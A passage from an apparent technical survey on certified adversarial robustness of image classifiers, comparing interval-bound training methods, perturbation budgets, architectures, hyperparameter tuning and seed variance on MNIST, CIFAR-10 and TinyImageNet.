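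For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. The test used only about 100 images per network, so it could have missed moderate departures from that shape. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images. Images that were hard to perturb successfully on one network tended to be hard on the others too. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions usually differ between digits. A single certified accuracy for the whole test set would not show these differences.

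The method is much less practical for larger networks. On convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, complete verification was too slow to give dependable distributions, so the gaps between the largest certified budget and the smallest budget with a known adversarial example depend on the verifier's time limit as well as the network.

### A fixed budget or a full curve

The ranking of networks can change with the budget. Risse and colleagues attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at different budgets. The table shows accuracy under attack for three of them, the last of which was trained with attacks and an extra term that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

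| Budget | Adversarial training (%) | Wong and Kolter's method (%) | Attacks and boundary term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the three at 1/255 and the worst at both larger budgets. Rankings by certified accuracy can also reverse. AD-CERT is ahead of SortNet at 2/255 but behind it at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every budget in one set and worse at every budget in the other.

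Evaluating at a single budget may also favor networks that are robust up to that budget but little beyond it. For a network trained on MNIST at 0.1, the slope of the error curve changed near 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget. Bosman and colleagues similarly object that two networks with the same certified accuracy at ε may differ greatly in how far beyond ε their predictions would hold.

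Whether computing a full curve is practical depends on the certificate. Distance nets and randomised smoothing give a radius for each image, so certifying the test set once produces the whole curve. Interval bounds need only one fast pass per budget. Branch and bound takes far longer. At the average speed of the 75-hour run on Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, a search with 12 runs per image would take more than five weeks.

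Curves also do not replace the comparisons in earlier sections, where researchers trained a separate network for each budget, sometimes with a larger budget in training than in testing. A network trained for 8/255 has lower clean accuracy than one trained for 2/255 can have, so its curve would understate what the same method can achieve at 2/255. A fixed budget is therefore reasonable for comparing training methods, but results at several budgets are more informative for choosing a network to use, even if a fast verifier can provide only a lower bound at some of them.

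### Starting from a real source of change

A budget has a clearer meaning when it comes from a known source of error, such as reducing the number of levels in each colour channel. If a program reduces 256 levels to 16 evenly spaced ones, the new levels are 17 steps apart, and rounding to the nearest one moves a value by at most eight steps. The smallest budget that covers this change is therefore 8/255. For a reduction to 86 levels, which are three steps apart, 1/255 is enough.

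The L-infinity ball is a poorer fit for random camera noise. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level (1/255), the budget must be about 4.7/255 to include 99% of noisy copies, because it has to cover the largest of 3,072 random changes. The ball then also includes images in which all 3,072 values have moved by 4.7 levels in the most harmful direction, which random noise would almost never produce. A certificate at this budget is therefore sufficient for the noise but much stricter than necessary.

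For a deliberate attacker, the budget has to be based on what limits the attacker. If people inspect the images, a study like Bartoldson and colleagues' can help estimate how large a change would go unnoticed or leave the class recognisable. If nobody inspects them, an attacker has no reason to stop at 8/255, or to change every pixel slightly instead of covering part of the image. Yang and colleagues warn that perturbations within L-infinity balls are only a small part of the possible attacks. Bosman and colleagues add that whoever must choose an acceptable perturbation in advance may not know what it is.

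## Why certified accuracy falls further on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST

CNN7 networks can reach about 94% certified accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.3, but only about 35% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, even though that budget is less than a ninth as large. With normal training, CNN7 is only about eight points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which is far too little to explain the gap of about 59 points in certified accuracy.

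### Where the accuracy goes

A network trained for certification has lower certified accuracy than a normally trained network's clean accuracy for three reasons. Certified training lowers clean accuracy, attacks fool the network on some images it still classifies correctly, and the verifier fails to certify some images that withstand the attacks. The table gives the percentage points lost to each, calculated from Mao and colleagues' benchmark. The MNIST network was trained with TAPS and the others with MTL-IBP.

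| Dataset and budget | Clean, normal training (%) | Given up in training | Lost to attacks | Not attacked, not certified | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 0.94 | 3.90 | 0.71 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 12.45 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 36.99 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 11.99 | 7.48 | 0.76 | 27.73 |

A perfect verifier could recover at most the points in the "not attacked, not certified" column. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is 0.61 of the 55.86 points lost. At 2/255, where the verifier leaves the most images undecided, it is about an eighth of the points lost. For these networks, training accounts for far more of the lost accuracy than incomplete verification does.

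The split between clean accuracy lost and accuracy lost to attacks depends on the training method. At 8/255, plain IBP loses 42.76 points of clean accuracy and 13.03 points to attacks, yet its certified accuracy is almost the same as MTL-IBP's. The total drop on TinyImageNet looks small partly because the normally trained network has less accuracy to lose. The certifiable network keeps 58% of that accuracy, compared with 94% on MNIST at 0.3 and 39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

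Networks also lose accuracy when they have to withstand attacks, even if nobody tries to certify them. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training. The next table splits the same total losses into the part above EDAC's accuracy under attack and the part below it.

| Dataset and budget | From normal clean accuracy to EDAC under attack | From EDAC under attack to certified accuracy |
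|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4.48 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 18.85 | 8.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.79 | 7.07 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 14.80 | 5.43 |

When the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 rises from 2/255 to 8/255, the total accuracy loss more than doubles, but the extra loss from requiring certificates does not grow. That extra loss is even smaller if the attacks missed some adversarial examples, as they may have. An explanation for the low certified accuracy at 8/255 therefore has to apply to attack-trained networks too. Certified training does lose much more clean accuracy than attack training at this budget, where MTL-IBP reaches 54.28% and EDAC reaches 78.95%.

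### Pixels that are almost black or white

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can remove most of a perturbation in its first layers. For any budget ε below 0.5, two ReLUs per pixel are enough:

$$t(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With ε = 0.3, a perturbed black pixel lies between 0 and 0.3, so the inner ReLU outputs 0 and t is 0. A perturbed white pixel lies between 0.7 and 1, so the inner ReLU outputs at least 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives at least 1, so t is 1. Interval bounds give exactly these values, so even IBP proves that perturbing these pixels cannot affect later layers. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes are an exception, because an attacker can move a value of 0.5 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, which moves t from 0 to 1.

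Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters. At a budget of 0.1, this made the network nearly as robust to attacks as the best defences of the time, without adversarial training. Networks adversarially trained on MNIST also learn such filters. On CIFAR-10, thresholding filters made no significant difference.

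Thresholding can also produce certificates. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a defence that replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few fixed values. When most pixels are far from the point where the nearest value changes, a perturbed image has few enough possible discretised versions for a program to check them all. The defence had an estimated certified accuracy of 96.43% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.1, above the 94.18% that Wong and Kolter had reached with a much more complicated method. On less structured data, according to the paper, the calculation may take too long or give no useful bound.

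The colour values in photographs have no such gap in the middle. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% would lie within 8/255 of any threshold. An attacker could then push about 190 values in a CIFAR-10 image across the threshold, and thresholding would turn each small change into a change of 1. Thresholding would also erase most of the detail that distinguishes the classes.

Fashion-MNIST helps separate this effect from image size, because its images, like MNIST's, are made of 784 grey pixels. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, trained CNN7 on it with SABR and certified 73.78% of test images at a budget of 0.1. Mao and colleagues certified 98.40% on MNIST with the same method and budget. Images of clothes contain many intermediate shades, but a shirt and a coat also look more alike than most pairs of digits,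 so pixel values may account for only part of the difference.

Thresholding convincingly explains why networks tolerate such large perturbation budgets on MNIST, but not what limits them on CIFAR-10, where they cannot rely on it.

### How many training images robustness needs

A network may need more training images to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple model in which the images of two classes scatter around opposite points, θ and −θ. The d entries of θ typically have size 1, and the random noise in each input is proportional to d^(1/4), which is about 7 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

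One training image is enough for an accurate classifier. The classifier uses the values of an image from the class around θ as weights and classifies a new image by the sign of the weighted sum. The noise largely cancels over many inputs, while the contributions from θ add up to about d.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving every input against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise, so the total is roughly d × d^(1/4), and the attack succeeds once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n training images divides the noise in the weights by √n. The classifier then withstands a budget of ε if, up to a constant factor,

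$$n\ \ge\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. The training images give a best estimate of θ, but if there are too few images, every entry of this estimate is smaller than ε. An attacker can then subtract the estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. The two classes now look the same to anyone who knows only the training images, so any classifier learned from those images is wrong about half the time.

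In a second model, every pixel is black or white and matches a template for its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a classifier that thresholds each pixel first can learn from a single image and withstand any perturbation that changes each pixel by less than half the distance from black to white. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes MNIST as closer to the black-and-white model, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN's house numbers as closer to the model with Gaussian noise.

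Networks trained against attacks overfit on CIFAR-10, as expected. Schmidt and colleagues' network resisted attacks on almost all the training images but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST, both figures were about 90%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

Later results on CIFAR-10 also fit this explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record-setting network on 500 million samples, most of them generated images. The network was also much larger than CNN7, so the extra data was not the only reason for its high accuracy under attack.

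A shortage of data explains less about certified networks. Altstidl and colleagues found that generated images help most when a network's training accuracy is far above its test accuracy, and even then the images raised the best certified accuracy at 8/255 by only 1.39 points. Interval-trained networks seem to overfit little at 8/255. When Mao and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, the certified accuracy of their IBP network rose from 55.45% to 55.99% at 2/255 but fell from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255. At 8/255, the network probably fits even the training images poorly.

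### Interval error at larger budgets

Suppose a neuron detects an edge by subtracting one input from its neighbour. A perturbation can change each input by up to ε, so it can change the difference by up to 2ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the edge between a white stroke and a black background has a difference of 1, which a perturbation can reduce only to 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an attacker can reverse any edge with a difference below 0.063, and an edge that faint may help to distinguish a cat's face from a dog's.

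The interval bound on this neuron is exact, so the lost edge is a real loss of information, not an error of IBP. Networks trained against attacks lose the edge too, but they can combine many faint edges that an attacker cannot all reverse in the most harmful way at once. IBP introduces error only when later layers combine these neurons.

Certified training keeps this error small by constraining the network's weights, and the constraint is stronger at larger budgets. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained at larger budgets had much higher propagation tightness, meaning their interval bounds were closer to the best possible ones. For MTL-IBP, they tried coefficients of 0.01 to 0.05 on the interval loss at the smaller budgets, but 0.4 to 0.6 on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Such a strong constraint seems hard to avoid at 8/255.

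With these larger weights, strong interval training leaves MTL-IBP's clean accuracy less than one point below normal on MNIST but 37 points below on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, thresholding can remove most of the perturbation before interval errors accumulate. CIFAR-10 networks have to use finer differences, which the constraints on their weights make harder to detect.

The number of active neurons shows a similar contrast. On MNIST at 0.3, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP have more active neurons than one trained with plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training yields more active neurons than plain IBP, but none of the other certified methods does. Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training still makes poor use of a network's capacity at large perturbation budgets.

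Interval error therefore explains the low clean accuracy of certified networks at 8/255 well. It explains much less of their low certified accuracy, which is only about seven points below the EDAC network's accuracy under attack. SortNet, which certifies images without interval bounds, gains about five points over MTL-IBP when trained only on real images. Its architecture is also very different, so avoiding interval error may not account for all of that gain.

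### Do the classes overlap?

If 70% of the animals that produce a certain blurry picture are cats and 30% are dogs, even the best classifier is wrong on that picture 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve over all images. Zhang and Sun use estimates of it between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are far too low to explain the accuracy lost at a perturbation radius of 8/255 unless the perturbations have some further effect.

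Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases the overlap between classes. A robust classifier has to give the same label to an image and everything in the ball around it, and near the border between two classes these labels conflict. They model this conflict by spreading each image's probability evenly over its ball, then calculate how much the spread-out classes overlap.

On Moons, an artificial dataset with two inputs and a known distribution, this gave an upper bound of 85.72% on certified accuracy at a budget of 0.15. Their certified network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the bound is 67.49%. AD-CERT has since certified 65.08%, so if the bound is right, there is little room for improvement at that budget.

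The CIFAR-10 bound depends heavily on how Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution of images. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. Because each image has 3,072 inputs, even 50,000 images are very far apart, and the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap in the estimate. The training images themselves are well separated. Moving each of the closest two images from different classes 2/255 toward the other closes less than a tenth of the distance between them.

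Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, so some uncertainty about the correct class is inevitable. They cite a study in which people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they were shown. This is good evidence that some labels are uncertain. But a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, so the result does not mean that small perturbations make a third of the images impossible to classify.

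Their formula can also give too low a limit even when the distribution is known, because it in effect applies the perturbation twice. Suppose there is one input variable, a perturbation budget of 0.1 and two equally common classes, one spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1.25 to 2.25. A classifier that switches classes at 1.125 is correct and robust on every point. The formula first spreads each class by 0.1, so the first reaches up to 1.1 and the second down to 1.15. It then counts any spread-out probability within 0.1 of the other class as lost, including the first class's tail between 1.05 and 1.1. This gives a limit of 99.4%, although 100% is possible.

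The 67.49% figure is therefore an estimate under strong assumptions, not a proven ceiling. Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifier already has a higher certified accuracy at 2/255, 68.2%, although the difference is small and its certificates are probabilistic. Zhang and Sun did not calculate a bound for MNIST, so their results cannot show whether overlap explains the difference between the two datasets.

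### The gap to accuracy under attack

Attack-trained networks provide another test of the overlap explanation, because overlap would limit them as much as certified ones. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Network | Measure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN7, MTL-IBP | Certified | 35.41 |
| SortNet with generated images | Certified | 41.78 |
| CNN7, EDAC | Under attack | 42.48 |
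| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | Under attack | 73.71 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | Under attack | 75.28 |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached the highest figure by modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. Before each activation function, it replaced values close to their training-set average with that average. An attacker then has to change a value by a larger amount to affect the next layer.

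This operation has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, which can also make it harder for gradient attacks to find adversarial examples. AutoAttack includes one attack that does not use gradients, but the last 1.57 points are still less certain than the original network's 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the original network first on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for accuracy under attack.

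The best accuracy under attack is 33.5 points above the best certified accuracy. If overlap limited every classifier to about 42%, AutoAttack would have to miss adversarial examples for a third of all test images. Attacks have failed that badly before, as on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but adversarial training has withstood years of attacks. Overlap is therefore very unlikely to explain why certified accuracy stops near 40%.

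Bartoldson and colleagues' human study showed some overlap at 8/255. But excluding the 727 attacked images that no longer fit their label raises the network's accuracy under attack only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The 33.5-point gap also does not show that a certifiable network could reach 75%. Less than one point separates SortNet from the attack-trained CNN7, and most of the rest separates that CNN7 from a much larger network trained on far more data. Nobody has certified the larger network, and its true robust accuracy could be well below 73.71%.

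### Images that defeat every certified network

Some images are much harder to certify than others. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified MNIST networks could certify each test image at 0.3. If the networks failed independently, all six would certify about 6,816 images, and all six would fail on practically none. Instead, all six certified 9,180 images and all six failed on 452. The TAPS network failed on 605 images, and about three quarters of those were the 452 that no network could certify.

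The 2,350 CIFAR-10 images that no network could certify at 2/255 make up about two thirds of the MTL-IBP network's failures. Mao and colleagues found similar overlap with other architectures and verifiers. They suggest that each image has its own level of difficulty and that training might work better if it started with easy images and then added harder ones.

The shared failures could also come from the training methods, since all six use interval bounds. For example, an image whose class depends on faint edges might be difficult for interval training but not for a distance net. However, the same images also tended to be hard to perturb across the normally trained MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, so at least some of the difficulty seems to come from the images.

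## How architecture, training settings and tuning change the result

Two networks trained with the same method can differ widely in certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, most of Mao and colleagues' improvement in plain IBP came from tuning. Their code certified 93.18% of the test images with the old settings and 93.80% with the new ones. On some benchmarks, tuning has raised certified accuracy more than any new loss function has.

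### Why CNN7 became the standard

CNN7 has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10 it has about 17 million weights, nearly all of them between the last convolutional layer, which has 32,768 outputs, and a hidden layer of 512 neurons. In 2021, Shi and colleagues found that CNN7 gave better results than other designs in every setting they tried. Later researchers kept using it so they could compare their methods with earlier ones.

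CNN5 has two fewer convolutional layers than CNN7, and in Mao and colleagues' library its certified accuracy on MNIST was about one percentage point lower at a perturbation radius of 0.3. They got very different results when they trained CNN5 with an older codebase. Both sets of runs used settings tuned for CNN7.

| Training | CNN7, Mao and colleagues' library (%) | CNN5, same library (%) | CNN5, older code (%) |
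|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.80 | 92.88 | 81.81 |
| SABR | 93.68 | 92.62 | 90.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.90 | 92.49 | 91.45 |

IBP is the best of the three methods for CNN5 in one codebase and the worst in the other, so comparisons between papers that use different code can easily mislead.

Residual networks have done much better than CNN7 in ordinary image classification, but not yet in this kind of certified training. De Palma trained an 18-layer residual network with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and got a clean accuracy of 74.01%, compared with 81.55% for CNN7. A CNN7 with a smooth activation function (hyperbolic tangent) reached 72.38%. The branch-and-bound verifier supported neither the residual network nor the hyperbolic tangent CNN7, so De Palma could certify them only with CROWN, which gave certified accuracies of 53.63% and 49.42%, respectively. The test was brief, and the residual network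 used the interval weight chosen for CNN7, so better settings might close some of the gap.

### Width, depth and propagation tightness

Interval bounds become looser as a network gets deeper or wider. Propagation tightness, the ratio of the best possible radius to the interval radius, shows how much. Take an untrained network with one hidden layer of n neurons, all active, and random weights centred on 0. An input affects an output along n paths. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n. Interval bounds add up the absolute contributions, which gives a total that grows like n. For normally distributed weights, the ratio is about 1.25/√n, and each further hidden layer of the same width multiplies it by the same factor again. With k hidden layers,

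$$\text{tightness}\approx\Big(\frac{1.25}{\sqrt n}\Big)^{k}$$

With 100 neurons per layer, the tightness of interval bounds is about 0.13 for one hidden layer and 0.016 for two. Making a single layer four times as wide only halves the tightness, so extra depth loosens the bounds much more than extra width does, at least at the start of training. Training then tightens the bounds by constraining the weights, and a wider network has more neurons left to classify with under those constraints.

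In 2024, Yuhao Mao and others recommended making networks wider instead of deeper. According to Kaulen and colleagues, that work found the best combination of width and depth in a CNN7 with twice the usual number of filters. Kaulen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by tuning five architectures separately: CNN5, CNN9 and three widths of CNN7. The wide CNN7 gave very good results, but other architectures produced some of the best compromises between clean and certified accuracy. For SABR, more than half of these came from the standard CNN7, especially those with high certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP, three came from the standard CNN7 and one from CNN5.

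In this test they limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which they acknowledge may favour smaller networks. The concern is reasonable, because in the 2026 competition the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide CNN7 as for the standard one, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Wider networks also take longer to tune. For MTL-IBP, the whole search took 409 hours with the wide CNN7, 237 with the standard one and 114 with CNN5.

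### Batch normalisation

CNN7 applies batch normalisation before every ReLU. It changes a neuron's input a to

$$\hat a=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{s}+b$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that input over a batch of images, and γ and b are learned. After training, μ and s stay fixed. The step is then affine and can merge with the layer before it, so it does not loosen the certificate.

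During training, μ and s depend on which images are in the batch. This can cause errors if a program saves memory by processing a batch in parts and adding up the gradients. Suppose a neuron's inputs for four images are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Normalising all four together gives −1, −1, 1 and 1 (with γ = 1 and b = 0). If the program normalises the first two and the last two separately, all four become 0 and the difference between the images disappears.

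Mao and colleagues found this error in earlier code, along with a second error in which μ and s changed between the attack and the loss calculation, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained. They now compute both statistics once per batch, from the clean images. De Palma uses attacked images instead. Kaulen and colleagues also used statistics from attacked images for SABR and MTL-IBP and still got better results than Mao and colleagues on two of three benchmarks, so the choice of images does not seem to be decisive.

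### Settings for different budgets

The most important setting in recent methods is the weight of interval bounds in the loss. The table's first three numeric columns show this weight, and the last shows the size of SABR's small box as a fraction of the full ball's radius. Kaulen and colleagues' values are from their networks with the highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | CC-IBP, De Palma | MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | SABR box, Mao and colleagues |
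|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.005 | – | – | – |

On each dataset, the larger budget needs a much larger weight, but the size of the budget alone does not determine the weight. A budget of 0.1 on MNIST is more than three times 8/255, yet a weight of 0.02 is enough, presumably because thresholding removes most of the perturbation.

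On TinyImageNet, the two MTL-IBP weights differ by a factor of 50. Mao and colleagues tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, so they could not have found the smaller values that later worked better. Kaulen and colleagues allowed weights from 0.001 to 0.5, and their best networks used weights near the lower end of this range on TinyImageNet and near the upper end on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also capped the radius of SABR's box at 0.5 times that of the full ball, which excluded the ratio of 0.7 that Mao and colleagues and De Palma both used at 8/255. A wider search might improve on some of their results.

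Other training settings also depend on the perturbation budget. At small budgets, Mao and colleagues improved both clean and certified accuracy by basing up to 30% of the loss on the unperturbed image. The penalty on large weights ranges from zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 0.00005 on TinyImageNet. For MTL-IBP, training with a one-step attack gave higher certified accuracy than training with a stronger one in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

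### Training beyond the tested budget

Like Gowal and colleagues, Mao and colleagues sometimes trained at a larger budget than they tested. They trained all MNIST networks for the 0.1 benchmark at 0.2, and the SABR and STAPS networks for the CIFAR-10 2/255 benchmark at 3/255. With this larger training budget, a new image that is somewhat harder to classify than the training images may still have a positive margin throughout the smaller ball used in testing.

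Training with a larger perturbation radius than the one being certified widens the interval bounds, so it works best where the network can meet the extra constraint or where certified accuracy matters more than clean accuracy. Among Kaulen and colleagues' IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one trained at almost exactly 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 62.20% and a certified accuracy of 28.33%. Another trained at about 11.7/255 had 50.98% and 35.35%. Other settings differed too, but Kaulen and colleagues identified the training radius as one of the strongest influences on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

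Methods that mix attacks with interval bounds can enlarge only the attack's perturbation radius, as MTL-IBP does on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This trains the network against larger perturbations without widening the interval bounds. For MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues' search chose an attack radius enlarged by a factor of about 2.3 on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but did not enlarge it at 8/255.

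### Searching for the whole trade-off

Most papers report one network per method and benchmark, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. If one network has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, the methods themselves may differ, or the researchers may have chosen different trade-offs between the two measures. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

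IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP were all tuned with the same search procedure. It first trains networks with ten random combinations of settings. A statistical model then predicts both accuracies for untried combinations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and the search trains the combination expected to extend the front the most. Each search ran for 100 trials and was repeated with three random seeds, for a total of 300 trials per method on each benchmark.

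Running branch and bound on every trial would have taken too long, so the search used only interval and linear bounds. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on selected networks from the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, ranking the MTL-IBP networks by interval and linear bounds gave almost the same order as ranking them by α,β-CROWN, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. The search may therefore have discarded some networks at 2/255 that branch and bound would have certified well.

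The table compares Mao and colleagues' networks with selected networks from the new fronts. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Mao and colleagues (%) | Kaulen and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.52 / 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
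| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
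| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

### Old methods, new settings

CROWN-IBP, from 2019, improved the most on CIFAR-10. At 2/255 it gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and almost four of certified accuracy. Recent work had dropped the clean loss from IBP and CROWN-IBP training, but the best CROWN-IBP network in the new search was trained with about three quarters of the total weight on the clean loss.

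The search also found that CROWN-IBP works better at 2/255 if it keeps its linear relaxation to the end of training, but better at 8/255 if it switches to plain interval bounds, as its inventors had done on MNIST. Mao and colleagues used the linear relaxation throughout, which probably explains much of CROWN-IBP's poor result at 8/255 in their benchmark.

On TinyImageNet, SABR gained about ten points of clean accuracy and eight of certified accuracy. MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy, about 2.5 points above the best result from distillation, although CC-Dist's clean accuracy is still about four points higher. Kaulen and colleagues think MTL-IBP improved mainly because they used a smaller interval weight and larger budgets in training. At 2/255, one of their SABR networks reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist, without using a teacher. Good tuning may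 therefore achieve some of what distillation does, and nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods as thoroughly.

At 8/255, the search produced little improvement. The highest certified accuracy was 35.74%, from an MTL-IBP network with a clean accuracy of 51.87%. All four methods contributed networks to the combined front, and those with the highest clean accuracy came from IBP and CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbation budgets has stalled since the first IBP methods. On MNIST at 0.3, tuned IBP matched every newer method, and they suggest that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit there.

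Shorter time limits than are usual in this field were enough for choosing between networks. Reducing the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds lowered certified accuracies somewhat but left nearly the same networks on the fronts. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Cutting the number of trials did more harm, although 50 per seed were often enough for a good approximation.

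### Tuning on the test images

Like most of the field, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, which makes results look better than they should. If 100 combinations of settings are equally good and their certified accuracies vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best will score about 0.75 points above the average. Its certificates on the test images are valid, but its lead is due to chance and would probably shrink on new images.

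To measure how much tuning on the test images matters, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every front was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test images, an even clearer result than at 8/255. Some of the loss may instead come from having fewer images to train on during the search.

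Tuning on the test set inflates the results of all these methods, so their ranking may stay the same. However, it favours the method that researchers tuned the most, which is usually their own.

### Differences between random seeds

The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. The table gives the average certified accuracy of plain IBP and of the best method on each benchmark, and the range of standard deviations across all six certified methods.

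| Dataset and budget | IBP (%) | Best method (%) | Standard deviations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.25 | TAPS, 98.50 | 0.03–0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.82 | TAPS, 93.90 | 0.05–0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.32 | MTL-IBP, 64.00 | 0.09–0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.99 | STAPS, 35.32 | 0.18–0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.87 | MTL-IBP, 27.49 | 0.19–0.42 |

The improvements over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet are far larger than the variation between seeds. The improvement on MNIST at 0.1 is small but clear. On MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best method's lead over IBP is too small to distinguish from chance.

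Comparisons between single runs need more caution. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two has a standard deviation of 0.42, so a gap of up to about 0.8 points could easily be chance. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist at 2/255 is only 0.48 points, and the differences between MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR are also below 0.8. Results vary less on MNIST, but AD-CERT's lead of 0.01 points over TAPS at 0.1 could also be chance, as could all the differences at 0.3 between AD-CERT, TAPS and well-tuned IBP. Many older papers also reported only the best of three seeds, which raises a result by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

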